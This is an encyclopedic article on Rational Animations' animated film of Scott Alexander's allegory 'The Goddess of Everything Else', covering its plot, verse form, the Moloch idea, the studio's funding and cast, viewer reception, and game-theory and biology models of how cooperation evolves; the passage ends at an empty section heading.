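# Rational Animations' film of Scott Alexander's "The Goddess of Everything Else"

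## The story, its author and the channel that filmed it

*The Goddess of Everything Else* is a short allegory in rhythmic prose that Scott Alexander posted on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 17 August 2015. It tells the history of life, from single cells to a civilisation among the stars, as a quarrel between two sisters. The Goddess of Cancer stands for competition and natural selection. The Goddess of Everything Else stands for cooperation, beauty and every aim other than surviving and spreading. The YouTube channel Rational Animations released its film of the story on 13 July 2023.

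Scott Alexander is the pen name of an American psychiatrist who began the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013, where he wrote about medicine, statistics, politics and philosophy and published some fiction. He now writes its successor, Astral Codex Ten. Many of his readers in 2015 came from the rationalist community, a loose network that formed around the web forum LessWrong and the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. Its members share an interest in reasoning well, and many worry about advanced AI. The story's 382 responses suggest a more mixed readership. A Catholic commenter explained purgatory at length, a libertarian distrusted the word "cooperation", and several people argued over whether *The Lord of the Rings* is dull. Alexander listed some related reading at the top of the post and singled out Yudkowsky's *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow*, an essay on how natural selection, a process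 without feelings, could have produced creatures that love.

### Plot

The Goddess of Cancer acts first. She stretches a clawed hand over the tidepools and gives her only command, "KILL CONSUME MULTIPLY CONQUER", and the water fills with tiny creatures fighting one another. Her sister then visits the living world four times.

The Goddess of Everything Else comes to the single cells on foot through a bog, with mud dulling her colours. She sings to them of flowers, an oak, a tiger, and dolphins in the spray. The cells long for all of it but say they cannot follow her, because the Goddess of Cancer made them and gave them her four words as their only goals. The Goddess of Everything Else lets them keep those goals, telling them that "even multiplication itself when pursued with devotion will lead to my service". The cells join into bodies, one turning into an eye and another into a neuron, and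 fly off to green islands. There they outbreed the cells that stayed in the swamp, so the cells that cooperate do better even by the Goddess of Cancer's own measure.

The Goddess of Cancer strikes back with each hand in turn, and Alexander gives each hand its own role throughout the story. With her left hand she calls to the parts inside a whole, in this case the cells within each body. Some of them start dividing for themselves, and falcons drop from the sky full of tumours. With her right hand she sets the wholes against each other, and the new animals hunt entire species to extinction.

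The Goddess of Everything Else comes out of the sea to the animals and shows them the beehive and the anthill, then the pair-bond, family and friendship. They reply that she moved them once, when the world was young, but they are individuals now and the Goddess of Cancer will allow no further change. She laughs, praises their loyalty to their mother and sends them back to breed, since every meal and every child will now bind them closer to her. Wolves form packs, fish form schools, and humans put down their spear-throwers and build villages. The Goddess of Cancer's left hand responds by tempting individuals. Some steal from the common store, and some lions hang back during the hunt and eat what the others have killed. In game theory, such an animal is a defector, which takes the benefit without helping, while a cooperator gives something up to help. Her right hand sends tribe against tribe.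 When the winners enslave the losers' women and children and add them to their own ranks, the Goddess of Cancer begins to think that tribes may not be so bad after all.

Next the Goddess of Everything Else descends from the sky in a rainbow, sits on a standing stone and offers the tribes a vision of religion, science, music, illuminated manuscripts, and white cities where nobody goes hungry. The humans still call themselves the Goddess of Cancer's creatures, but now they refuse because the other tribes will kill any tribe that shows weakness by beating its swords into ploughshares. The Goddess of Everything Else kisses each of them on the forehead and promises that the chieftains who chase this "impossible vision" will end up with larger empires and fuller coffers. Trade, cathedrals, steamships, democracies and stock markets follow. The Goddess of Cancer, furious, screams at kings, presidents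 and bishops. Her left hand brings riots, coups and civil wars, and her right hand launches the missiles. Afterwards the builders and scientists, "even the artists", dust themselves off and go back to work.

*The Goddess of Everything Else* leaves out the other species from the rainbow onwards. A reader of the LessWrong copy called this a leap in the reasoning. She wrote that Alexander raises the problem of war between species, then lets one species unite and dominate the rest. She wanted a version in which humans coordinate whole ecologies.

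The Goddess of Everything Else makes her last visit to modern people. She arrives from the void, sits on a park bench and sings to the children about an end to death, rewritten genomes and a galaxy "lit up with consciousness", where "omnibenevolent angels" rule billions of beings, no two alike. (Readers disagree on whether the angels are a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task.) One listener finds the courage to say that people remain bound to their natures. This time, instead of offering a bargain, she asks them what they think she has been doing all these years. She has been chiselling away at her sister's work, and none of it remains in them. "I won you by pieces", she says, and tells them to go and "do everything else". People leave Earth and spread "over stars without number".

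That final image bothered some readers. A LessWrong reader thought it sounded more like the old four-word command than its opposite. A commenter on Slate Star Codex wrote his own closing line, in which the Goddess of Cancer looks at the spreading and sees that it is good.

### The reversal of Tolkien

Before the story starts, Alexander rejects the idea that "only Good can create, whereas Evil is sterile". His example of this idea is Morgoth, the original dark lord of Tolkien's mythology, who cannot make living things and so corrupts Elves into Orcs. Alexander thinks the idea is "entirely backwards", and that evil "teems with fecundity" while good "just mutates and twists" what evil has made.

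The plot follows this literally. The Goddess of Cancer brings all life into being. Her sister works only by altering those creatures, which exist to copy themselves, and cheerfully describes her own powers as "devious and subtle", as a tempter might. The underlying biology is ordinary Darwinism. Things that copy themselves fill the world, and everything else, such as an eye or a friendship, has to arise as a modification of something built for copying.

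An old argument supports Tolkien's view, and a commenter on Slate Star Codex put that argument to Alexander by quoting C. S. Lewis. Lewis held that people do wrong in pursuit of pleasure, money or safety, never for the sake of badness itself. Those things are good as far as they go, so wickedness is always the pursuit of something good in the wrong way. A purely evil power would still need existence, intelligence and will, which are also goods, so it would have to borrow them. On this account the Goddess of Cancer cannot be purely evil, because she gives the amoebas life. The objection applies more to Alexander's word "Evil" than to his plot. His goddess wants one thing without limit, not badness for its own sake, and a reader could call her Replication without changing the story.

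Other commenters compared the story to religious ideas. Several thought of Gnosticism, in which a lesser and hostile maker built the material world and rescue comes from elsewhere. One of them contrasted the story with Augustine's view that God made nature good and creatures then spoiled it. In Alexander's version, nature starts out bad and redemption means leaving it behind. The Catholic commenter rejected the Gnostic label because some Gnostics taught that sparks of the divine lie trapped in matter, and she found no such sparks in the story. She may have rejected it too quickly, since the amoebas say that the four commands are their only goals, yet they sigh with longing at the sight of an oak tree, and Alexander never explains where the longing comes from.

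### Form

Alexander laid the text out as prose, but much of it scans. The basic unit is a group of three syllables with the stress on the middle one, which students of verse call an amphibrach. The creatures' refusal is made of exactly three:

> your WORDS have no POW-er to MOVE us

Rationalists also perform the piece aloud at Secular Solstice, their midwinter evenings of songs and readings, and Alexander's *The Goddess of Everything Else (Abridged)* is a version for two voices. According to a note for the first reader, who plays the Goddess of Everything Else, most of her lines follow this verse pattern "very loosely" and should sound sing-songy. Two commenters on the original post said the rhythm reminded them of Kipling, and another begged Alexander to rewrite it all as a poem.

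The metre seems to get stricter as the story goes on, though not steadily. The first sentence already keeps to it. It loosens for jokes, such as the aside "you know the spiel by now", and holds for long stretches in the goddess's last speech and in the story's last three sentences.

Repetition gives the story more of its structure. Each visit includes "a dream of a different existence", and each of the first three is followed by "As soon as she spoke it was so", which echoes Genesis. The Goddess of Cancer "said what she always says". Because these phrases recur, a reader notices when one is missing. The cells, the animals and the tribes all tell the Goddess of Everything Else that her words have no power to move them. The modern listener omits that line, just before the Goddess of Everything Else announces that it is no longer true. Alliteration becomes denser in the lists ("businessmen,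 bishops, boards, bureaucrats, bosses") and in the run of f's when the Goddess of Cancer flares out of a factory furnace.

### Moloch and the multipolar trap

Alexander had already written about the theme behind what the tribes say about their neighbours. His 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch* uses the name Moloch for competition that makes everyone give up what they value although nobody wants that result. This happens through multipolar traps, situations in which each competitor gains by sacrificing some value, so all sacrifice it and end up worse off. Suppose everyone in an office likes having their evenings free. One employee starts answering e-mail at ten at night and looks keener than the rest when promotions come round. Her colleagues copy her until they all answer at ten, and then nobody looks keener and they have all lost their evenings. Anyone who stops alone will look less keen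 than the others and have a worse chance of promotion.

Alexander did not link the essay from the story, but Rational Animations linked it in the film's description. One commenter attributed Alexander's omission to modesty and supposed that regular readers would make the connection themselves. The commenter was unsure whether the Goddess of Cancer is all of Moloch or only one side of him. The two figures differ in that Moloch strips values away, while the Goddess of Cancer also made the creatures that came to hold them. The name Moloch has stayed in use. In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, published a podcast episode called *Visualizing Moloch* about a different short film, which is about the race to build AI.

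### Rational Animations

Emanuele Ascani and his partner Michela Biancini started Rational Animations in February 2021. Ascani, who posts online as "Writer", wrote in *Introducing Rational Animations* that the aim was to make animated videos about rationality and effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. He wanted to bring these ideas to a wider public and raise money for charity. In April a grant from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund paid for equipment, a narrator and six months of the animator's salary. The early videos covered Bitcoin, the halo effect and people's tendency to underestimate how long a job will take. Ascani posted them on his old YouTube account, which still had Minecraft clips from his teens, including one that showed a working artificial neuron. Some forum members found the clips unprofessional,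 but Ascani warmly defended the one about the neuron.

Larger funding soon followed, most of it from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that supports work on catastrophic risks. It recommended two grants totalling $285,000 in November 2021 and a further $1,000,000 in May 2023, two months before the Goddess film came out. Published figures for the next grant differ. Good Ventures' *Rational Animations* (2024) lists €1,370,000 (about $1.5 million), awarded in February 2024, while Open Philanthropy's *Rational Animations video animation costs* lists €2,740,000 (about $2.98 million). The second figure is exactly double the first in euros, so the grant was probably topped up later.

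The studio has confirmed a total of $4,395,132 in grants. *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers* (2025) includes that figure and tries to compare channels by minutes of viewing per dollar. Rational Animations had the most views of the explainer channels but ranked eighth because, according to the lead author, it spends more than all the others combined. A rival YouTuber complained that the comparison undervalued the studio's audience, but the ranking was the same without any adjustment for audience.

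As the channel grew, a larger share of its videos were about AI. In late 2023 and early 2024, videos on AI alternated with others on extreme poverty, forecasting and deaths from diarrhoea. Between January and July 2025, Ascani announced six videos on LessWrong under the name Writer, and five were about AI. In 2021 he had promised not to advertise even LessWrong aggressively, but one of these five videos, made with the campaign group ControlAI, ended with a call for viewers to act through that group. When a reader objected, Ascani conceded that general advice on what to do would probably have aged better.

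By April 2025, the channel had 351,000 subscribers and 46 videos, according to vidIQ's *Rational Animations YouTube Channel Stats* (2025). Its description mentioned a remote team of about 40 people with a particular focus on AI safety. In a later appeal for new board members, Ascani gave figures of 450,000 subscribers and 32 million views. By then the studio was a tax-exempt American nonprofit. All three of its board members were also employees, and two of them were a couple. Ascani called this "not ideal" and asked for at least two outsiders, partly so that someone independent could decide on salaries.

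Rational Animations planned from the beginning to adapt other people's writing, and Ascani's launch post invited readers to suggest LessWrong articles for animation. Several of the resulting films use stories by Yudkowsky. "Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps", which the narrator reads word for word, is about a people who care only about the number of pebbles in a heap, some of whom assume that any sufficiently clever machine would come to care about it too. In *That Alien Message* (2024), humanity decodes a slow trickle of bits from another civilisation, which illustrates how much a superintelligence could do with very little information. Both stories are indirect arguments about AI. The Goddess film has no machine in it, except perhaps the angels, and is about where values come from.

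## How the film presents the story, and how it was received

Rational Animations credited Alexander as the film's writer. Evan Streb led the animation, Epic Mountain did the music and sound design, and three artists made the backgrounds. The YouTube page lists the producer as ":3", a typed cat's face. In the description, the studio recommends the Moloch essay and Alexander's *Studies on Slack*, which is about what living things and companies can develop when competition lets up for a while. The studio also thanks about fifty patrons by name, including a Scott Alexander, though it is unclear whether he is the author.

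Robert Miles narrates the film, and Liv Boeree voices both goddesses. Krystle Futrell voices the single cells and the animals, and Lucas Shuneman voices the humans.

### The narrator and the goddesses

Miles and Boeree had both talked publicly about the dangers of AI before the film came out. Miles has posted videos on the subject for more than a decade, and Shapira calls him its most popular teacher on YouTube in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Communicator*. He studied computer science at Nottingham and dropped out of a PhD. In early 2023, days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, he described his fear of an arms race between AI developers in a video for the channel Computerphile. Lethal Intelligence's *Curb your AI safety* later discussed that video and concluded that by 2025 his worst fears seemed to have come true. He also explained the basic reasons for expecting smarter-than-human AI to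 end badly for people in a podcast conversation that *Interview w/ Rob Miles* summarises. He told Shapira that the people running AI companies "think that they're building a god" and carry on even though they see a double-digit percentage chance that success would drive humanity extinct.

Boeree came to the subject through poker. She trained in astrophysics, played poker professionally for about twelve years, and won a European Poker Tour title and a World Series of Poker bracelet. According to Hear This Idea's *Liv Boeree on Healthy vs Unhealthy Competition*, she founded a nonprofit in 2014 that has raised more than $14 million for effective charities.

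Boeree's favourite example of a multipolar trap comes from Instagram. She noticed that her photographs got more likes when she used a filter that subtly adjusted her face, and that she no longer liked the originals after seeing the filtered versions. Other influencers told her that the filters made them feel terrible too, but each still had a reason to use them because she expected her rivals to. Boeree thinks AI companies are in the same position. In Clearer Thinking's *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023), she said that Google DeepMind was once alone in the race to general-purpose AI, but that as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta joined in, each company had more reason to spend on progress and less reason to spend on safety.

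Boeree had discussed similar ideas on stage with the technology critic Tristan Harris two months before the film's release, as shown in Summit's *Tristan Harris and Liv Boeree Talk Game Theory*. She later gave a TED talk on the subject and asked an effective altruism forum for feedback in *TED talk on Moloch and AI*. A researcher in AI alignment and game theory approved of nearly everything but questioned her appeal to company leaders who would refuse to play Moloch's game. The researcher thought such leaders might lose their jobs.

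Boeree says that Alexander's Moloch essay inspired her to start making videos, and in some of them she dresses up as Moloch. Playing Moloch led her to invent an opposite god, Win-Win, who is mischievous and enjoys a contest but steps in when one starts to do harm. The Goddess of Everything Else has a similar temperament but a different goal. Win-Win is strong enough not to mind having Moloch around sometimes, while the goddess keeps chiselling away at her sister's work until nothing of it remains.

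One viewer of the film heard "a cheekiness in her voice", as if it were all a game to her. The viewer later added that the voice actor, presumably Boeree, had joined the replies to talk about the performance.

### The wording, on film and on stage

Casting one actor as both goddesses makes them sound related. Alexander's 2015 text on Slate Star Codex calls them sisters only once, when the Goddess of Cancer loses her temper over skyscrapers and stock markets and thinks of "her slut of a sister". The phrase alliterates, but it is awkward for a film meant for the general public.

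Rational Animations does not seem to have published a transcript. The leading comments mention neither the insult nor the preface about Tolkien, so it is unclear whether the film includes either. They do give clues about other passages. Two viewers treat the goddesses as sisters, and one of them jokes about a mother who is a "scary control freak" and an aunt who is a "cool hippy lady", so either the film conveys the relationship or these viewers had read the story. Another viewer quotes the creatures' refusal almost exactly as Alexander wrote it. A fourth viewer explains that cancer comes from old single-celled habits that a body normally suppresses, which suggests that the film includes the scene in which cells rebel and falcons fall from the sky.

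The version for Secular Solstice is easier to compare because its full script is online. Alexander's abridged text omits the Tolkien preface, the tumours and the sentence containing the insult. It also cuts the park bench, and the coral reef and flock of doves that the Goddess of Everything Else leaves behind her in the original. Without the tumours, the audience never learns why the other goddess is called the Goddess of Cancer.

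The Solstice script also weakens the argument by cutting the line that says the newly joined cells outbred those left in the swamp. It stops as the joined cells reach their islands, so listeners learn that the cells cooperated but have to guess that cooperating made them more numerous.

The Solstice script also divides the voices differently. The reader who plays the Goddess of Cancer also speaks every refusal, so the cells, animals and humans all answer in the voice of the goddess who made them. That suits creatures who call themselves "wholly her creatures". Oddly, the same reader also delivers the happy ending, in which people spread over the stars. In the film, the creatures have voices of their own, and the actor changes when humans begin to speak for themselves.

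Other performers have adapted the story more freely. Jackie Dragon's *The Great Reckoning*, an episode of a podcast from the Church of Infinite Harmony, mixes lines from it with an original song, a poem by Thomas Hardy and a poem by Yeats in an AI-generated voice. The church celebrates the sanctity of all life aboard what it calls "mothership Gaia". Dragon describes the Goddess of Everything Else as a force that bends her sister's will without opposing it, and wonders whether human history follows "a grand plan, or a way out, or a stroke of luck".

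### One goddess changes shape

Alexander briefly describes the goddesses' appearance, giving the Goddess of Cancer a crab's claws and her sister a dress of peacock feathers. He then varies the sister's entrances, from the mud of the bog to the stardust of her last visit, while the Goddess of Cancer usually comes out of a fire.

The film keeps the claws of the Goddess of Cancer, who hardly changes in appearance, but it gives the Goddess of Everything Else a different body at each visit. According to one of the top comments, by a viewer called Deltexterity, she first resembles a simple many-celled organism, then an animal, then a human, and finally the stars. Alexander's refrains have a similar effect, but a reader has to notice the repeated words, while a viewer can see the contrast whenever either goddess appears.

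The Goddess's changing body also strengthens her message. In the text, she describes a future to the cells, and they reply that it cannot be theirs. In the film, they hear about cooperation from a creature that already looks like many cells working together. At her last visit, she again looks like the future she is offering. In the middle two visits, she appears to the animals as something like an animal and to the humans as something like a human, so she seems more like one of them than a picture of what they might become.

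Two viewers concluded from the design that the Goddess of Everything Else is evolving, and one added that she does so along with her sister's children. This does not fit Alexander's text, in which natural selection belongs to the Goddess of Cancer, who is dismayed when cooperation among animals softens its "lean, lovely winnowing". The peacock feathers in his text better represent how the Goddess of Everything Else relates to natural selection. Peacocks evolved their showy trains because peahens prefer to mate with males that have them, so she is wearing a product of competition.

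The sequence can also look like a ladder, with each form replacing a lower one. Evolution has no such direction, and most living things are still single cells. Alexander's story has the same weakness once it stops mentioning the other species, but the film makes it more noticeable by showing a series of ever grander bodies.

The Goddess of Cancer may also seem less resourceful on screen than on the page. She has only one command, but she keeps finding new listeners for it, from cells to company boards. Her unchanging appearance can hide how well she adjusts to whatever her sister has just built.

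### What viewers made of it

Published viewing figures cover the whole channel. OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis*, an AI-generated profile from August 2026, lists 470,000 subscribers and 34.2 million views across 118 uploads. It names the film among the fable-like videos behind the channel's success but gives no separate view count for it. The average of about 290,000 views per upload is a poor estimate of the film's views because one video of Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical simulation, accounts for 5.5 million of the total.

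Comments are the main evidence of what viewers thought. The eighteen viewer comments near the top of the film's page are all favourable. Five admire how one goddess changes while the other stays the same. Two enjoy the contrast between one goddess's careful argument and her sister's four-word reply. Another compares that four-word command to the "4X" genre of strategy games, whose players explore, expand, exploit and exterminate. Two call the film a modern fairy tale.

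These eighteen comments are a poor sample of the audience. YouTube tends to lift comments that attract likes and replies, and bored or unconvinced viewers have little reason to write one. Nobody seems to have surveyed the film's viewers or tested whether it changed their minds, and the press does not appear to have reviewed it. The comments can show what some enthusiastic viewers noticed. None of the eighteen mentions AI or Moloch, which is striking given the channel's concerns and the two best-known voices in the cast. People who had not come for an argument about AI could evidently enjoy the film as a myth about life.

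The response on LessWrong was smaller and mostly warm. One reader praised Boeree's voice acting and the animation, and told the team that its work was "professional quality now". Another considered replacing his avatar of twelve years with a picture of the Goddess of Everything Else. A third ranked the film just below the studio's earlier one about the eradication of smallpox, mainly because he preferred that film's message. In the one long criticism, a reader said the ending might be naive and warned that lifting people above their natural desires could end beauty.

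On YouTube, one viewer took the story as a reply to people who excuse cruelty as natural. This viewer wrote that nature is killing and pillage but also community, hope and love, which is a kinder view of nature than Alexander's. A commenter on Slate Star Codex had earlier described a similar view, which the philosopher John Hick traced to Irenaeus, an early Christian bishop. In that view, creation is good but unfinished, and redemption means perfecting the nature creatures already have.

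Two other viewers took the story to be about compromise. One liked that the Goddess of Everything Else never fully solves the problem, and thought the battle between the sisters was endless "because it is natural". The other wrote that people may never lose the need to kill and conquer but can reduce the suffering it causes. Alexander's story ends in a final victory for the Goddess of Everything Else, but each of her earlier visits ends in something like a compromise, with tumours, theft or missiles soon after each gain. These two viewers may have found that pattern more believable than the victory.

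## Does competition produce cooperation?

The cells, animals and tribes in Alexander's story end up cooperating because they keep obeying the Goddess of Cancer, which is nearly the opposite of what he had argued a year earlier.

### The rats that gave up art

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) imagines a few rats arriving on an empty island. Food is plentiful, so they spend their spare time making art. Their descendants fill the island until food runs short, and then the rats that give up art to forage all day raise more young than the rest. Eventually no artists remain. The survivors gain nothing from the extra foraging, because all their competitors now forage as hard as they do.

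Alexander thinks that employers who want to pay well lose out to stingier ones in the same way, and that cancer cells outgrow healthy ones in the same way too. He has many more examples, which *Notes From Moloch* sorts into types such as prisoner's dilemmas and races to the bottom. (In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, though both would do better if both cooperated.)

Since people still make art, something must be slowing the process down, and Alexander names four things. One is spare resources, as when a dead whale sinks to the sea floor and the animals there can live easily until they have eaten it. Another is physical limits, since a slave owner who never lets his slaves eat or sleep soon gets no work out of them. Competition can also reward people for serving others, as when a shop wins customers by selling what they want. Finally, people can coordinate, for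 example by setting up a government that punishes cheats. Alexander expects technology to weaken the first three, so he puts real hope only in coordination. The essay ends by looking to a Gardener, a single power strong enough to stop the competition.

Some critics thought this too gloomy. *Meditations on Moloch* seems to assume that people are completely selfish, and *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that making them 95% selfish already gives niceness a chance. Richard Ngo's *Meditations on Mot* questions whether Moloch explains anything. Ngo blames Mot, another ancient Canaanite god, for all the technology people lack, then points out that nobody needs a god to explain this, because technology is hard and everyone starts without it. He thinks the same is true of coordination. If he is right, we need to explain the successes of the Goddess of Everything Else rather than those of her sister.

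The story looks like a more hopeful answer to the same problem. LTP, a commenter on Slate Star Codex, found its message almost opposite to the essay's, because the Goddess of Everything Else smiles as though her victory were certain, while resisting Moloch in the essay takes enormous effort. Another reader replied that the story was a dream of a possible future and the essay was closer to practical reality. But most of the story is about the past. If cooperators did outbreed their rivals in the swamp, competition does not always work as it does on the rats' island.

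### Two games

Jonah Wilberg has tried to model both gods mathematically in a series of LessWrong posts. His *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas* starts by observing that an ordinary prisoner's dilemma happens once and nobody dies out, whereas the rats' story needs many generations in which the losers disappear.

In the model, each individual in a large population either always cooperates or always defects. Individuals meet in random pairs, and their payoffs determine how many offspring they have. Two cooperators each get R, the reward, and two defectors each get P, the punishment. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

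Suppose that T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and that half the population cooperates. Everyone is equally likely to meet either type, so a cooperator averages (3 + 0) ÷ 2 = 1.5 offspring and a defector averages (5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 3. The cooperators' share of the population therefore falls from 50% to 33% in the next generation, then to 18% and 6% in the two after that. The average number of offspring also falls, because everyone meets fewer cooperators. A single defector would start the same decline in a population made up entirely of cooperators.

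In a follow-up post in December 2025, Wilberg matched the Goddess of Everything Else to a different game, called Harmony, in which R > T > S > P. If R = 5, T = 3, S = 2 and P = 1, and the population again starts as half cooperators and half defectors, cooperators average 3.5 offspring and defectors 2. The cooperators' share rises to 64% after one generation and 75% after two.

Harmony describes what the goddess achieves better than how she achieves it. In that game you do better by cooperating whoever you meet, so there is no temptation to defect. A lion that hung back from the hunt would go hungry. In the story such lions eat well while the pride suffers, so the animals are still playing something like a prisoner's dilemma. Somebody has to change the payoffs to turn that game into Harmony, and choosing Harmony as the model does not explain who does it or how. Wilberg acknowledged the problem,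 writing that the two separate models show "effectively nothing" about how the two forces interact.

In his next post, in February 2026, he looked for the link in changes to the prisoner's dilemma itself. One change is to let the same pair meet repeatedly. An individual can then play tit for tat, cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move. Against this strategy, a constant defector gets a large payoff once and small ones from then on. If w is the chance that a pair will meet again after each round, tit for tat can persist against constant defectors when w is greater than (T − R) ÷ (T − P). With the payoffs above, w must be more than one half.

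Repeated interaction could explain much of the cooperation among wolves and merchants, who can recognise a cheat and remember what it did. It is less useful for explaining how cooperation starts, because a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses the first round to each of them and has nobody to cooperate with. It also fits poorly with the story's first scene, where single cells join up without a long history of interaction.

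### The left hand against the right

Alexander's story contains a possible link between competition and cooperation. The Goddess of Cancer's left hand divides each group from within, and her right hand sets groups against each other. Alexander treats both as ways of wrecking her sister's work, but competition between groups can restore cooperation that has broken down within them, because groups full of cooperators usually do better than groups full of cheats.

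The next example uses the first set of payoffs again but divides the population into two equal groups, one with 90% cooperators and the other with 10%. Individuals meet only members of their own group.

| | Cooperators at first | Average offspring | Cooperators one generation later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative group | 90% | 2.89 | 84% |
| Selfish group | 10% | 1.29 | 2% |
| Whole population | 50% | 2.09 | 59% |

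The share of cooperators falls in both groups but rises in the whole population, because the cooperative group has grown more than twice as fast. That group started with half the population and now has 69% of it, so its 84% share of cooperators counts for more in the total. The left hand is at work inside each group, where defectors outbreed cooperators, and the right hand is at work between the groups, where in this case a difference in growth is enough without a war.

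The gain does not last if the groups stay as they are. Over the following generations, the overall share of cooperators goes from 59% to 64%, 59%, 47% and then 31%. Defectors keep gaining inside the group that started out cooperative, and once almost everyone belongs to that group, little competition between groups remains to offset their gains.

For cooperation to last, groups have to break up and re-form in a way that brings cooperators together more often than chance would, generation after generation. Mixing alone would reduce the cooperators' share. If both groups merged after the first generation, it would fall from 59% to 43% in the next.

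Culture may help human groups stay different from each other even while people move between them, because newcomers can learn a group's customs. A struggling group can also copy a successful neighbour. *Research Call Friday 31st Oct*, a set of discussion notes on Moloch and evolutionary game theory, suggests selection between groups as a way out of the trap and adds that the account should include culture rather than be purely genetic.

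### Yeast, amoebas and elephants

*The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, describes several occasions when competitors merged into something larger. Separate genes joined into chromosomes, one simple cell took in another, single cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies with sterile workers. In many of these cases, things that could once reproduce alone can now reproduce only as part of the whole.

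One of these mergers took place before Alexander's opening scene. Vadim Kosoy, commenting on Slate Star Codex, pointed out that amoebas have mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply most of its energy, and that mitochondria descend from bacteria that moved in with another cell. The trillion screaming amoebas therefore already owe something to the Goddess of Everything Else. (Another commenter answered that the cell which swallowed the bacterium must itself have been fairly amoeba-like.)

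Alexander's cells also differ from real ones in that they start as warring strangers. An animal's body normally grows from a single fertilised egg, so its eye cells and neurons have almost exactly the same genes. A skin cell that dies for the body helps copies of its own genes survive in the egg or sperm. Biologists express this with Hamilton's rule, which says that evolution favours helping when r × b > c, where b is the benefit to the one helped, c is the cost to the helper, and r measures how much more likely than chance the two are to share the genes for helping. For identical cells r is 1, so evolution favours helping whenever the benefit is greater than the cost.

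Starting each body from one cell also forms the groups anew each generation. A cheating mutation may spread through part of a body, but most of the next generation will not inherit it. Any offspring that do inherit it will have it in every cell, so the cheating cells will have no cooperators to exploit.

William Ratcliff and colleagues (2012) watched a simple version of this happen in brewer's yeast, which normally lives as single cells. They grew ten populations in tubes. Every day they let the yeast settle briefly and moved only what had reached the bottom into fresh food. Clumps sink faster than single cells, and within sixty days snowflake-shaped clusters dominated all ten populations. New cells in these clusters stay attached to their mothers after division, so every cluster is a family of near-identical cells. Larger clusters later evolved a higher rate of cell death. Ratcliff thought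 this helped them, because the dead cells made weak points where small offspring clusters could break away.

A newer form of the experiment has gone on for years. Ozan Bozdag and colleagues (2023) reported that over 600 daily rounds of selection, five populations unable to use oxygen evolved clusters visible to the naked eye. These clusters were about 20,000 times larger than the first snowflakes and about 10,000 times tougher. Their cells had grown longer and their branches had tangled, so breaking one connection no longer broke the cluster.

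The yeast experiment shows that single cells can evolve into simple groups quickly, and that competition is enough to drive the change. But the researchers set up the competition so that clumps would win, and the clumps were made of similar cells, with nothing like an eye or a neuron. The cells were also relatives from the start, so they had no hostility to overcome.

Social amoebas are a better test of whether strangers can cooperate. When food runs out, thousands of them crawl together and build a stalk with spores on top. The cells in the stalk die, and those in the spores survive. Because the amoebas gather from the surrounding soil, unrelated ones can end up in the same structure. Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues (2011) kept amoebas mixing with non-relatives for many generations and found that cheats spread, including some that could no longer build a stalk on their own. When the researchers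 kept relatives together, cheats of that kind could not take over. Cheats would probably have spread among the strangers in Alexander's swamp too.

Alexander's account of tumours is closer to the science. Athena Aktipis and colleagues (2015) treat cancer as cheating within a body and list the rules that cancer cells break. Healthy cells limit their own division, die when they should, share resources, do their particular jobs and look after their surroundings. Cancer cells gain by ignoring these rules until the body dies, and normally they die with it. A few cancers outlive their hosts. One, found in dogs, spreads during mating and has passed from animal to animal for thousands of years.

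Bodies have evolved defences against cancer because they compete with one another. Sam Rosen wrote on Slate Star Codex that cancer stays in check only because individuals compete and those with poor defences die out. Elephants do not get far more cancer than people, even though they have about a hundred times as many cells. One likely reason is that they have about twenty copies of TP53, a gene that stops or kills damaged cells, while people have one. In the story's terms, the Goddess of Cancer drives both cancer and the competition that restrains it.

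None of this makes the Goddess of Everything Else's progress inevitable. Simple multicellular life has evolved at least 25 times, but large bodies with many kinds of cell have appeared in only a handful of lineages. The merger that produced mitochondria seems to have succeeded just once. Most living things are still single-celled, and they are doing well after more than three billion years.

### Tribes and empires

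People are harder to experiment on, but Peter Turchin and colleagues (2013) tested a similar idea with a simulation of Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BC to AD 1500. Each square of the map began with a small farming community. Communities could develop customs and institutions that held large societies together, but these were a burden to maintain and tended to decay. A community that conquered its neighbour could impose its own institutions on it, and warfare intensified as chariots and cavalry spread from the steppe. The simulation accounted for about 65% of the variation in where large states existed.

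That is good support for the scene in which strong tribes absorb weak ones and the Goddess of Cancer starts to warm to them. It fits the Goddess of Everything Else less well, since it suggests that cities and laws may have come more from conquest than from dreams of alabaster. The match with the map doesn't prove this, because places with good farmland and easy travel might have produced large states for other reasons.

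A commenter called Max credited bloodshed with most human progress. He thought Europe had advanced through constant war, but added that China and Japan had stagnated despite many deaths. Another reader pointed out that these examples counted against his theory. A third objected that China had led the world in technology for much of its history. War may help build large states in some conditions, but many wars have not done so.

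Alexander links to *Specific vs. General Foragers vs. Farmers*, by the economist Robin Hanson, above the story. Hanson's account of civilisation is less heroic. In his view, farming societies used religion and social pressure to make people work and fight in ways that foragers would have disliked. Now that people are rich and the pressure is weaker, they are drifting back to forager tastes, such as leisure and equality. If he is right, some of what looks like a victory for the Goddess of Everything Else may be temporary, like the plenty from a dead whale, and end when the wealth runs out.

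Matthew O, another commenter, thought the whale was coal and oil. He compared these fuels to a huge supply of "sugary agar" for bacteria and argued that modern societies could be kind to everyone only while it lasted. Wilberg makes the related point that critics cannot refute the Moloch essay just by showing that people cooperate a great deal today, because the essay allows for good times when resources are plentiful. This makes the essay hard to test against recent history. It affects the evidence from cells less, because bodies have survived hundreds of millions of years of scarcity.

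### One goddess or two

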